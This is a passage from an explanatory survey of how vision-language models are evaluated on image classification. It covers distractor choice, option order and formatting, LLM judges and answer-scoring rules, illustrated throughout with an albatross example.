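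Qwen3.6's answers show why distractors from the same dataset lowered accuracy so little. When the true class was listed, Qwen3.6 picked a wrong class 33% of the time with distractors from the same dataset and 21% of the time with distractors from other datasets. But with distractors from other datasets, it also wrongly answered "None of the above" more often, 26% of the time instead of 18%. This is probably because a model that mistakes one tomato disease for another can pick the wrong disease when it is listed, but answers "None of the above" when the distractors come from other datasets.

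### Which task looks hardest

Ranario and colleagues also divided the classes into four tasks. The average accuracy of the eight models, in per cent, was:

| Task | Same dataset | Other datasets | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 49.0 | 52.0 | 30.5 |
| Pests and damage | 43.5 | 49.1 | 26.2 |
| Species | 40.0 | 50.0 | 14.6 |
| Quality and ripeness | 40.5 | 37.1 | 39.5 |

Quality and ripeness was the hardest task when the distractors came from other datasets and the easiest when no options were listed. Its labels are everyday words such as "ripe" and "unripe", which a one-sentence description of a fruit is likely to contain even when no options are given, so removing the list reduces performance only slightly.

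The score with distractors from other datasets may instead be low because some of those distractors were true. A banana labelled "ripe" in one dataset could also be "fresh" or "good" in the terms of another. Distractors that name diseases of other crops don't have this problem.

The species task, the closest to naming an albatross, shows the opposite pattern. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 40.0% when the distractors were other species from the same dataset, and to 14.6% without a list of options. Ranario and colleagues argue that the difficulty is in naming the species, not in telling the images apart. They cite YOLO11 as evidence, a small image classifier they trained on ten labelled images per class. It identified 79.5% of the species images correctly, its best result on any of the four tasks.

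That shows the photographs contain enough detail to separate the species, but not that the VLMs can use it. The ten-point drop with similar species suggests that telling them apart is part of the problem. Naming is another part, because some of the labels are abbreviations or codes that a model could hardly produce without seeing them.

### When the right answer is missing

Leaving the true class out of the options tests whether a model compares each option with the image or just picks the best one available. In the agricultural study, when the true class was missing and the distractors came from the same dataset, the models picked a wrong class in 32% to 60% of cases. Most models picked a wrong class more often than "None of the above".

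When the wrong options came from other datasets, seven of the eight models chose "None of the above" more often when it was correct, but also when the list contained the true class. Qwen3.6's rate of choosing it rose from 42% to 57% when it was correct and from 18% to 26% when it was wrong.

Signal detection theory can separate these two effects here as well, if a correct "None of the above" counts as a hit and a wrong one as a false alarm. Calculated from the average rates, the seven models' *d′* is between roughly 0.4 and 0.9, and changing the source of the distractors changed it by at most about 0.1. The implausible options made the models more likely to choose "None of the above" but hardly better at detecting when the answer was missing.

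The share of such questions also affects which model appears best. If *r* is the share of questions without the true class, then

accuracy = *r* × (accuracy when the class is missing) + (1 − *r*) × (accuracy when it is listed)

With distractors from other datasets, Ministral was right on 66.5% of the questions without the true class but on only 29.8% of the others. Its overall accuracy therefore depended on *r*, the share of questions without the true class. When Ranario and colleagues raised *r* from 30% to 50%, accuracy rose by 7.7 points, and when they lowered it to 10%, accuracy fell by 7.2, although the model's behaviour had barely changed. The choice of *r* also affects rankings, as Muse-Glimmer would be first of seven models at 50% and fourth at 10%. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of question avoids this dependence on *r*.

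Removing the "I don't know" option had a smaller effect, changing multiple-choice accuracy by between −2.7 and +2.4 points. Models that had used it mostly switched to "None of the above", which raised accuracy when the true class was missing from the options and lowered it when the true class was listed.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on video questions in *When No Answer Is Correct*, replacing the right option with "None of the above". On EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 72.0% of the original questions correctly and chose "None of the above" in 60.6% of the altered ones. GPT-4o scored 65.6% and 31.0%. InternVL3-8B had the highest accuracy on the original questions, 79.2%, but chose "None of the above" in only 9.6% of the altered ones. A model can therefore have high multiple-choice accuracy and still almost always choose a wrong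 option when the right one is missing.

When the list had no "None of the above" option and the prompt didn't mention that every option might be wrong, no model objected more than 2.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of poor understanding, because the models may have been following the prompt's instruction to select one of the options. Asking models to reason step by step about each option helped when "None of the above" was available. On Video-MME, another video benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B's detection rate rose from 17.4% to 48.2%, while its accuracy on the original questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%.

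Newer models have a related weakness. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) changes the image instead of the list, by editing out an essential part of the object shown. It reports that nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, correctly said the part was not visible for 39.6% to 70.1% of the edited images. They were right on at least 94.2% of the unedited images, so they understood the question and knew what the part looked like.

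### The order of the options

Evaluators shuffle the options because many datasets put the right answer in one position too often. *Revisiting Compact Streaming Video Memory* (2026) gives an extreme example from part of a video benchmark. A program that always chose A scored 49.1% with the original order, more than any of the real methods, and 17.7% after shuffling. Shuffling changed the real methods' scores by at most 3.5 points, so those methods had probably made little use of the pattern.

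Shuffling removes this shortcut, but the answer to a single question can still depend on the order. Ranario and colleagues asked seven of their models every multiple-choice question in five random orders. Each model's overall accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 points. However, only 27% to 64% of questions got the same answer in all five orders, depending on the model and the type of distractor.

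The average is stable because the changes cancel out. When the models answered the same questions twice, with the same order but different random seeds, 380 to 1,018 answers per model and format went from right to wrong, and 371 to 975 went from wrong to right. So the order isn't the only cause of the changes. The models also sampled their answers at random from the likely ones, and even with a fixed order, only 44% to 84% of the answers were the same in three runs.

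Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, removed that randomness by always taking the most probable token, so any change in an answer came from the order of the options alone. They tested three open models on 1,500 video questions, with each question's options in ten orders. The answer changed at least once in 54.0% of cases, while the score on any one benchmark moved by at most 5.8 points. Of the answers that were right in a given order, 39% were wrong in at least one other.

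A preference for certain letters explains little of this instability. In a check on 100 questions, removing the letters reduced the share of unstable answers only from 53% to 49%. Close decisions explain more. Among the fifth of questions where the model's preferred option had the smallest lead, 89.6% of answers changed with the order of the options, compared with 48.5% among the rest.

The order of the options can affect any comparison between formats. A VLM may choose "albatross" when it is option C and "gull" when the same four birds are in another order. An evaluator who asks the multiple-choice question only once and compares the result with a yes/no answer could record a disagreement that would not have appeared with another order.

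*Moment-Video* (2026), another video benchmark, asks each question in as many orders as it has options and gives credit only if the model finds the right option every time. A model guessing independently in each order would pass a four-option question about once in 256 attempts. A multiple-choice score this strict isn't comparable with a yes/no score from a single attempt, because a model is much more likely to pass the yes/no question by luck.

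### Letters, brackets and separators

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, changed only the typography of the answer options. They combined four ways of marking the options (capital letters, small letters, numbers and Roman numerals) with four ways of punctuating the marks and three ways of separating the options. This gave 48 versions of each prompt, such as "A. gull, B. pelican" and "(a) gull; (b) pelican". They tested seven models on five datasets and controlled for the order of the options.

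Model rankings often changed with the format of the answer options. On A-OKVQA, a test of general knowledge about pictures, LLaVA-OneVision moved from second-last to first when the option labels changed from lowercase letters in double brackets to capital letters with dots, and the options were separated by commas instead of line breaks. Its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between the two formats.

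Much of this comes from the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. It may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so that "A" never appears in the prompt as a separate token. The model is then expected to answer with a token that isn't in the list. Without the separate token, accuracy was on average 43 points lower for LLaVA-1.5, 31 points lower for LLaVA-OneVision and 18 points lower for Qwen2-VL. Accuracy did not fall for Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4, and Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the letters separate. Because these drops come from a failure to handle the list, they aren't evidence about whether a model recognizes what is in the picture.

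The effect was smaller in some newer models. On V\*Bench, a test of small details in large images, the best and worst of the 48 versions differed by 9.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4.2 points for GPT-5.2-mini.

Rosenthal and colleagues then removed the options and compared the models' multiple-choice ranking with their open-ended one. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way, −1 if they order every pair the opposite way, and around 0 if they are unrelated. τ was 0.09 on A-OKVQA, 0.52 on HRBench-4K (another test with high-resolution images) and 0.67 on V\*Bench. If there were no ties, the two rankings put the same model ahead in about 55%, 76% and 84% of pairs.

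With only seven models, a few changes in rank order can change τ considerably, and the LLM judge that marked the open-ended answers may have made mistakes. The result is good evidence that the two formats can rank models differently, but not that their rankings always agree weakly.

More recently, Piercy and colleagues got a very different result when they tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from July 2026, on six video benchmarks. Neither shuffling the options nor replacing the letters with numbers changed its accuracy by more than 1.3 points on any of them.

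The two findings can be reconciled. Rosenthal and colleagues searched for the best and worst of 48 versions, which produces a larger difference than changing the labels once, and their largest effects were in older models whose tokenizers merged letters with brackets. The 1.3 points are also a difference between average scores, which can stay the same while many individual answers change, as Zhu and colleagues found with smaller models. For a current frontier model, the choice of letters is probably a minor concern when comparing overall scores, but those scores can't show whether the model's answer to a particular question is stable.

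### When the right option stands out

A model can sometimes pick the right option without being given the question. Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025), in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, gave five VLMs the image or video and the options from six benchmarks but left out the question. Average accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 61.1% when the question was included.

They call this easy-options bias and attribute it to wrong options that have little to do with the picture. If the question is "What is behind the bird?" and the options are a rock, a piano, a bus and a sofa, a model only has to find which of those objects is in the picture. To test this explanation, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image but doesn't write answers. Choosing the option with the highest score was right 42.1% of the time.

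In the five benchmarks for which they counted, between 79% and 94% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of the five models without the question. Much of this could be chance, since five independent guessers would together get at least one right answer on 76% of four-option questions. The share that all five models answered correctly is more informative. It was between 14% and 35%, while independent guessing would produce about 0.1%.

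When questions are made from labels, a model that ignores the question may still be doing the task properly. "What bird is this?" adds almost nothing to a photograph and a list of four birds, because the task is to find the name that best fits the picture. CLIP can choose "albatross" from such a list by comparing each name with the picture, although it can't produce the name itself. A correct multiple-choice answer therefore shows only that the model can match the correct name to the image better than the distractors.

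### Letting language models write the distractors

Hard distractors take people a long time to write, so researchers have begun to automate the work. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, built a system called AutoConverter, which turns an open-ended question and its answer into a four-option question. It runs GPT-4o in several roles:

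1. Five proposers write wrong answers, each based on a different kind of mistake: misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image, faulty reasoning, mishandling data, or being misled by the question's wording.
2. A reviewer criticises the proposals, and the proposers revise them.
3. A selector picks the three most difficult distractors.
4. A checker compares them with the correct answer and rates the question from 1 to 5, where 5 means that it is confident that only one option is right.
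5. If the rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors, up to three times.

For the albatross, a proposer might suggest "gannet", a large white seabird with dark wingtips. It might also suggest "mollymawk", which would be a bad distractor because mollymawks are albatrosses. The checker is meant to catch such cases. People examined 2,400 questions to test how well it works and found that 95% of those rated 5 had a single correct answer, compared with 84% of those rated 4 and 51% of those rated 1 or 2.

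On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, four older VLMs averaged 41.8% with the original human-written wrong options, 46.0% with wrong options from a simpler automatic method, and 40.7% with AutoConverter's. AutoConverter's options were therefore about as hard as the human-written ones, at least for these models.

However, harder questions are not always better. Without the refiner, the four models' average accuracy fell further, to 37.8%, but the checker's average rating also fell, from 4.69 to 4.28. Some questions had probably become harder only because a "wrong" option was also correct.

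The same danger applies to GroundAttack, the remedy that Zhang, Li and Fernando propose for easy-options bias. A VLM first describes the picture, and a language model uses the description to write 128 wrong answers. GroundAttack then groups these by meaning and takes from each group the one that a CLIP-like model scores as the best match for the picture. The distractors are therefore varied and visually plausible.

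On NExT-QA, a set of five-option video questions, GroundAttack's new distractors lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 79.6% to 50.4%. When the model wasn't given the question, its accuracy fell from 62.3% to 25.6%, close to the chance level of 20%, which shows that GroundAttack removed most of the shortcut. The drop with the question is harder to interpret, because choosing the distractors that best match a picture also makes it more likely that one of them is true, like the gull on the rock behind the albatross.

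## Open-ended questions and the grading of free answers

Asking "What bird is this?" without options avoids the problems that distractors cause, but it makes the answer harder to score. A VLM can reply in any words, while most datasets record one name per picture. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for matching replies to labels, and the choice of rule can change a model's score by more than 40 points.

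### Correct answers that differ from the label

A true answer can be broader or narrower than the label, as "seabird" and "black-browed albatross" are for a picture labelled "albatross". It can also be a synonym. *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets* (Ging, Bravo and Brox, 2024) gives the example of a VLM that answered "a mountain lion" for a picture labelled "cougar". A true answer can also name something else in the picture, such as a rock next to the albatross.

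Kisel and colleagues' annotators relabelled one ImageNet picture from "breakwater" to "albatross" and "mountain". GPT-4o answered "seagull". ImageNet has no class for gulls, and Kisel and colleagues use the picture to show how a fixed label set forces a choice on objects it doesn't cover. The bird may therefore be a gull that the annotators put in the closest available class. If so, GPT-4o was right about the bird, but a scorer that compares words would mark it wrong against either set of labels.

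*On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a VLM's wrong answer names something else in the picture. A separate tagging model listed the contents of each image, and between 30% and 60% of the VLMs' wrong answers closely matched one of its tags. Some of these answers probably named the right object too generally, because a tagging model may well list "bird" for an albatross.

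### Four ways to score the same reply

Suppose a VLM has replied to "What bird is this?" and the label is "albatross". Evaluators commonly use one of these readouts:

1. Exact match: convert the reply and the label to lower case, remove punctuation, and check whether they are identical.
2. Text inclusion: clean both texts in the same way and check whether the reply contains the label.
3. Nearest label: use a text encoder, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors (called embeddings), to encode the reply and every label in the label set. Find the label whose vector has the smallest angle to the reply's vector, and count the reply as right if that label is "albatross".
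4. LLM judge: give a language model the question, the label and the reply, and ask whether the reply is correct.

The table shows how these rules would treat some possible replies. The last two columns give expected results, because the actual results depend on the encoder or the judge.

| Reply | Exact match | Text inclusion | Nearest label | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Albatross" | Right | Right | Right | Right |
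| "The bird is an albatross." | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| "Mollymawk" | Wrong | Wrong | Right if the encoder knows the word | Right if the judge knows the word |
| "Seabird" | Wrong | Wrong | Depends on the label set | Depends on the instructions |
| "A gull, not an albatross" | Wrong | Right | Uncertain | Wrong |
| "A rock" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Text inclusion can be too lenient as well as too strict. If the correct answer is "albatross", it gives full credit to "a gull, not an albatross" and to a list of five birds that includes the albatross.

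The nearest-label rule assigns every reply to one of the dataset's labels, which the VLM isn't shown. Suppose the VLM answers "seabird" for a picture of an albatross. The reply will probably count as right if the albatross is the only seabird in the label set, and wrong if there are ten others. The score for the same reply therefore depends on which other classes the dataset has.

Ging and colleagues graded the same answers from LLaVA, a 2023 VLM, by several rules. The answers were about objects cropped from ImageNet pictures. LLaVA's accuracy was 0.0% by exact match, because it writes long answers, but 23.2% by text inclusion and 45.1% by nearest label. The correct label was among the five nearest for 72.1% of the answers.

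An LLM judge can raise the score much further, but sometimes by accepting answers that are too general. Conti and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to judge answers about car and aircraft models. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 0.0% by text inclusion and 76.7% with the judge, the highest of 13 VLMs. But it came last when they measured how close the best-matching phrase in each answer was to the label. The judge had accepted its mostly general answers, so the 76.7% doesn't show that it can recognise particular cars and aircraft. In another of their examples, the judge accepted "food" for a Caesar salad.

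Text inclusion was still in use in 2026. *Fine-R1* (2026) reports that Idefics2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B each scored 11.0% on bird species by this method. The score counts only answers that contain the exact species name, so the models may have recognised more of the birds.

### The dispute over whether VLMs are bad at classification

The choice of readout was central to a dispute that began with Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* They tested ten VLMs and found all ten classified images much less accurately than CLIP, even though some used CLIP as their vision encoder. When given no list of classes, LLaVA-1.5-7B named 22.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while its CLIP encoder scored 74.8%.

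The VLMs were scored by text inclusion, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the label. On StanfordCars, where each label gives the make, model and year, no VLM scored above 0.3% when the prompt did not list the possible labels. GPT-4-Turbo went from 0.1% to 58.2% when the prompt listed all 196, so its near-zero score mostly shows that it does not write out such labels unless it is given them.

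CLIP also had the advantage of choosing from a list. Zhang, Unell and colleagues tried to remove that advantage by calculating the probability LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned to each class name and taking the most probable one. Accuracy rose to 35.3%. When they also adjusted for each name's probability without the image, it rose to 47.6%, which cut the gap to CLIP from 52 points to 27.

The results of Ging and colleagues give a second estimate of how much of the deficit comes from the readout. On the cropped pictures where the nearest-label rule raised LLaVA's score from 23.2% to 45.1%, a CLIP model scored 77.9%. The better readout therefore closed 40% of the gap between LLaVA and CLIP, compared with 48% in the experiment with probabilities. For VLMs from 2023, the readout thus explains a little under half of the deficit on ImageNet.

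Zhang, Unell and colleagues attribute the rest to training data. VLMs did worse on classes that were rare in their training data, and LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 85.7% on ImageNet after further training on that dataset. Before this further training, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal features identified 77.1% of the pictures, so the features already held most of the necessary information, but the model didn't turn it into the right name.

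*Revisiting MLLMs* (2024) replied that newer VLMs were much better. LLaVA-OneVision beat LLaVA-1.5 by more than 26 points on average. But it used multiple-choice questions, so its high scores don't contradict low scores on open-ended ones. Conti and colleagues returned to open-ended questions and found that VLMs usually beat CLIP-based methods that also work without a list of classes, but were still far behind CLIP given the list.

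### One model, from 99.6% to 74.7%

In March 2026, Kisel and colleagues argued that these conflicts came from how each study had asked and scored its questions. They had VLMs classify the same ImageNet pictures by choosing from four options, by choosing from all 1,000 class names listed in the prompt, and by answering an open-ended question. Their strongest VLM was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was already old by then, because technical problems kept them from testing GPT-5 reliably.

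For the multiple-choice test they took 625 pictures, one per class. The similar distractors came from two sources. One was BERT, a language model, which picked class names with similar meanings. The other was the image classifier EVA-02, whose past mistakes showed which classes look alike. These are the accuracies on the original labels, in per cent:

| Model | Random distractors | Similar names | Similar-looking classes | All 1,000 names |
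|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 99.28 | 88.59 | 79.93 | 42.56 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 99.64 | 92.68 | 83.72 | 63.68 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.34 | 93.13 | 85.80 | 64.16 |
| GPT-4o | 99.62 | 95.86 | 90.66 | 74.69 |

The models all score nearly perfectly on four-option questions with random distractors, differing by less than 0.4 points, but they differ by 32 points when the prompt lists every class name. Random distractors therefore make the four-option questions useless for comparing these models, and the questions miss most of the models' errors.

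Multiple-choice questions with random distractors also hide wrong labels. For 55 of the 625 pictures, the annotators had found at least one valid class, but the original label was not among them. GPT-4o still chose the original label for nearly all of these pictures, because no random distractor fitted better. For the 36 that had a single new label, GPT-4o chose that label 52% of the time when the options included both it and the original. A score of 99.62% can thus include many answers that misidentify what is in the picture.

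### Answers from outside the list

The larger test used 31,250 pictures. When the prompt listed all 1,000 classes, the models sometimes answered with a name that wasn't on the list, despite instructions to choose from it. Under strict scoring such an answer is always wrong. Kisel and colleagues also scored these answers with the nearest-label rule, which they used for the open-ended questions as well. The table gives the results on the original labels, in per cent:

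| Model | Answers outside the list | Listed, strict | Listed, nearest label | Open-ended, nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 26.8 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.9 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 |

A fifth model, PaliGemma 2, could not take such a long list as input and scored 37.1% on the open-ended question.

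Between 22% and 36% of the answers outside the list used only words from one of the class names; "keyboard" for "computer keyboard" would be an example. GPT-4o declined to answer in 6% of these cases. Most of the remaining answers were other names.

Mapping these outside answers to the nearest label helped less often than the published totals suggest, because the totals count every answer as correct when a picture has no valid label. Without those pictures, mapping corrected 21% of the outside answers from InternVL3.5, 23% from GPT-4o, 32% from Qwen3-VL and 40% from LLaVA-OneVision.

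LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL did better without the list of 1,000 class names, even though the list contains the right answer. Kisel and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found open-ended questions harder only because they mapped the answers to classes poorly. That fits these two models, but GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 still lost more than five points without the list. A list that long is also hard to use for reasons unrelated to vision. When the models had to answer with a class's number instead of its name, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% to 7.7%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 74.2% to 70.2%.

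The comparison between formats also depends on the text encoder. Qwen3-VL's open-ended accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 68.7%, depending on the encoder and how the class names were encoded. The worst combination would have put open-ended accuracy six points below accuracy on the strictly scored list, while the best put it five points above. The published scores use the encoder that gave each model its highest open-ended accuracy on these same pictures, which slightly favours the open-ended format.

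Sending pictures in batches could also have inflated the scores. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL ten pictures at a time to save money. When all ten came from the same class, the models tended to give them all the same label, and accuracy on the original labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0% for GPT-4o and from 63.5% to 77.0% for Qwen3-VL. Kisel and colleagues mixed the classes to avoid this, but many datasets store their pictures by class, so an evaluator who sends them in that order would get a similar boost by accident.

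### How much better labels help

Scoring with the new labels raised the other VLMs' best results by more than GPT-4o's 6.0 points: 10.8 for PaliGemma 2, 8.6 for LLaVA-OneVision, 8.3 for InternVL3.5 and 7.9 for Qwen3-VL. Up to 4.3 points of each gain come automatically from the pictures without a valid label, and pictures with several labels are easier to get right. But EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, lost 0.1 points under the same rules, and its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. Part of its advantage on the original labels probably came from having learned the annotators' habits, including their mistakes.

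The new labels also reduced the difference between GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL on open-ended questions to less than one point (77.6% and 76.7%). With the list, GPT-4o still led by eight points. Anyone comparing how many objects these models recognise therefore needs to state the question format.

The new labels are also open to revision. Annotators re-examined difficult pictures where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, without knowing the source of each suggestion. In about half of the cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to the existing labels. Seeing the suggestions may have influenced them, but many of the answers counted as errors were evidently defensible.

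For wildlife, wrong labels can matter even more. An expert relabelled 159 pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets and found that 30% of the original labels were wrong. With the corrected labels, GPT-4o's accuracy when all class names were listed rose from 64.2% to 84.3%. These four classes were known to have bad labels, so bird labels may be better. Still, a VLM's low score on species names is weak evidence until an expert has checked the labels.

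### When an answer is too general

If a VLM answers "a bird" for the albatross, the evaluator doesn't know whether it could have been more specific. A person would ask. Ging and colleagues automated this with a follow-up question:

1. Ask a general question, such as "What's this?", and score the reply with the nearest-label rule.
2. If the reply is wrong, collect the broader categories above the true label, for instance "seabird", "bird" and "animal".
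3. Use the text encoder to find the category closest to the reply.
4. If the similarity reaches a set threshold, ask "What type of bird is this?", with the category from step 3 in place of "bird". Otherwise ask "What type of object is this?"
5. Score the new reply.

On ImageNet, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 57.1%, and one version of InstructBLIP improved from 39.7% to 55.1%. Across eight models, scores rose by an average of 32% relative to the original.

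The follow-up question can give the model a hint. The threshold in step 4 is meant to prevent this by limiting the question to a category the model has already mentioned, but it doesn't prevent it completely. The candidate categories all come from the true label, so they are all correct, and naming one the model hasn't mentioned gives away part of the answer. For example, if the model replied "a large bird over the sea", the closest category might be "seabird", which is more specific than the model's reply.

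The procedure also includes the follow-up only after wrong answers, so a model can correct a mistake but can't lose a point by changing a right answer. Some of the gain would therefore occur even if the follow-up contained no information. A fairer test would include the follow-up after right answers as well, and report how much of the gain remains when the follow-up always uses the word "object".

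A simpler alternative is to give the same hint for every picture. Conti and colleagues replaced "What type of object is in this image?" with questions such as "What type of flower is in this image?", which turned an average of 12.5% of the general answers into specific ones. Adding only "Be specific." made the answers worse. For the albatross, "What bird is this?" already contains this hint, but "What species of bird is this?" would also show how much detail the evaluator wants.

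### Partial credit

Evaluators can also give partial credit. In *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025) place both the reply and the label in a tree of categories and compare the paths from the top of the tree to each. Hierarchical precision is the share of the reply's path that also lies on the label's path, and it falls when the reply contains something wrong. Hierarchical recall is the share of the label's path that the reply covers, so it falls when the reply is too general. The hierarchical F1 combines the two as an ordinary F1 score does.

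Suppose the path to the label is animal, bird, seabird, albatross. The scores would be:

| Reply | Path | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albatross | Animal, bird, seabird, albatross | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Seabird | Animal, bird, seabird | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Bird | Animal, bird | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Gull | Animal, bird, seabird, gull | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Woodpecker | Animal, bird, woodpecker | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
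| Black-browed albatross | Animal, bird, seabird, albatross, black-browed albatross | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Precision separates the true but general answers (1.00) from the false ones. F1 doesn't, because it scores "gull", which is wrong, higher than "bird", which is right. It is therefore better to report precision and recall separately. However, "black-browed albatross" loses precision even if the bird is one, because the label doesn't specify the species.

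Ordinary text comparison can't replace the tree. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues took species labels and their broader categories from a biological taxonomy and checked whether text measures rank the closer categories higher. Kendall's τ with hierarchical recall was only 0.07 for exact match and 0.09 for text inclusion. Using CLIP to compare the category name with a photograph of the species gave 0.49. But someone has to build the tree, and a program has to find where a free answer such as "some kind of large gull" belongs in it.

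### How reliable LLM judges are

An LLM judge can handle synonyms and long sentences without a tree or a label set, but it also makes mistakes. Researchers usually measure these by having people grade a sample of the same answers. When Ging and colleagues did this for short-answer questions about everyday pictures, GPT-4's verdicts had a correlation of 0.97 with human ones when the prompt included ten examples, compared with 0.91 for text inclusion and 0.53 for exact match. Llama 2 without examples reached only 0.80, so a weak judge can be worse than text inclusion, which simply searches the answer for the label.

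Newer checks, most of them on text-only tasks, find about nine in ten verdicts correct. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, the judge Qwen3-32B agreed with human markers on 92.67% of 300 answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to grade four models' answers to questions about obscure facts. The judge agreed with three human annotators on 90% to 93% of the answers. The models' scores moved by only 1.44 points on average, because most of the errors cancelled out, and their ranking stayed the same.

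However, all four scores rose, so this judge was slightly too lenient. GPT-5.6-Sol, which was also the judge, gained the most, 2.0 points, while the others gained 0.9 to 1.5. That difference is too small to show that the judge favours its own answers, but it is a reason to use a judge that isn't among the models being tested.

The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on how good the tested model is. Let *a* be the true accuracy, *m* the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

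measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

With *m* = 5% and *f* = 10%, a model with a true accuracy of 30% gets 35.5%, and one with 80% gets 78%. The judge raises the weak model's score, lowers the strong one's, and shrinks the difference from 50 points to 42.5. An evaluator who has estimated *m* and *f* from human-marked answers can reverse the formula:

*a* = (measured accuracy − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

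This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every model. A judge that accepts "seabird" for "albatross" will have a much higher *f* for a model that tends to give general answers, which can change the ranking, as it did with LLaVA-OneVision on cars and aircraft.

Judges also differ in strictness. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), which tested VLMs, had four judge models from OpenAI and Google mark the same 250 answers. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. When they disagreed with people, it was mainly because they were too lenient or looked only for keywords. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026), by contrast, the judge scored answers 0.1 to 0.3 points below the human average because it penalised flawed explanations more heavily, though it ranked the models in the same order. Replacing the judge with text similarity can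 matter more. In the agricultural study, it raised scores by 4.7 to 17.4 points.

Some of this variation comes from forcing a yes-or-no verdict on answers that are partly right. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a judge that gives 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match and 4 for an exact one. The judge marks each answer twice, with the reference answer and the model's answer swapped the second time, because it may favour whichever text comes first. The final score is the average of the two marks after each is divided by 4, so "seabird" would get 0.5 if the judge called it a partial match both times.

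A judge that sees only the label can't check whether the photograph contains a rock. *Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification* (2024) instead gave the judge the picture and a list of nouns, and asked which of them were visible. Its scores for the answers from 397 models differed noticeably from human marking, but the rough order of the models was similar. Such a judge can accept "rock" as a true answer, but like the models it grades, it may confuse albatrosses with gulls.

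How much a judge's agreement with people tells us also depends on who those people are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's ratings of 1,600 text summaries with those of two groups. The average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they were not answering at random, but their ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' either. The choice of people may matter just as much for species names, because markers who can't tell a mollymawk from a gull would agree with a judge that makes the same mistake.

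## How one set of probabilities can give three different answers

Even with a correct label and faultless grading, a VLM could answer "no" to "Is this an albatross?", choose "albatross" from a list and write "gull" when asked openly, all without changing its estimate of what the photograph shows. An idealised model with four probabilities is enough to demonstrate this. A real VLM differs from this model because it has no fixed table of bird probabilities to use for each question.

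### One estimate and three rules

Suppose an idealised VLM looks at the photograph and arrives at albatross 0.40, gull 0.35, gannet 0.15 and pelican 0.10. To answer a question it has to turn these numbers into words, and each format needs its own rule:

- **Yes/no:** say "yes" if the probability of the named bird is above a threshold, here 0.5.
- **Multiple-choice:** divide each listed bird's probability by the total for all the listed birds, and choose the bird with the largest result.
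- **Open-ended:** write the most probable string of words.

The albatross's 0.40 is below the threshold, so the answer to "Is this an albatross?" is "no". From the four options the VLM picks "albatross", which has the highest probability. The open-ended rule works on strings instead of birds, and an albatross has more than one name. If the VLM divides the 0.40 evenly between "albatross" and "mollymawk", each gets 0.20 and the most probable string is "gull". An evaluator would record one right answer and two wrong ones. Small changes to the questions or the rules give other combinations:

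| Question | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this an albatross?" | Threshold 0.5 | No |
| "Is this an albatross?" | Threshold 0.3 | Yes |
| "Is this a gull?" | Threshold 0.5 | No |
| "Is this a gull?" | Threshold 0.3 | Yes |
| Multiple-choice | All four birds listed | Albatross (0.40) |
| Multiple-choice | Gull left out | Albatross (0.62) |
| Multiple-choice | Albatross left out | Gull (0.58) |
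| Open-ended | One name for the albatross | "Albatross" (0.40) |
| Open-ended | Two equally likely names | "Gull" (0.35) |

### Where to put the threshold

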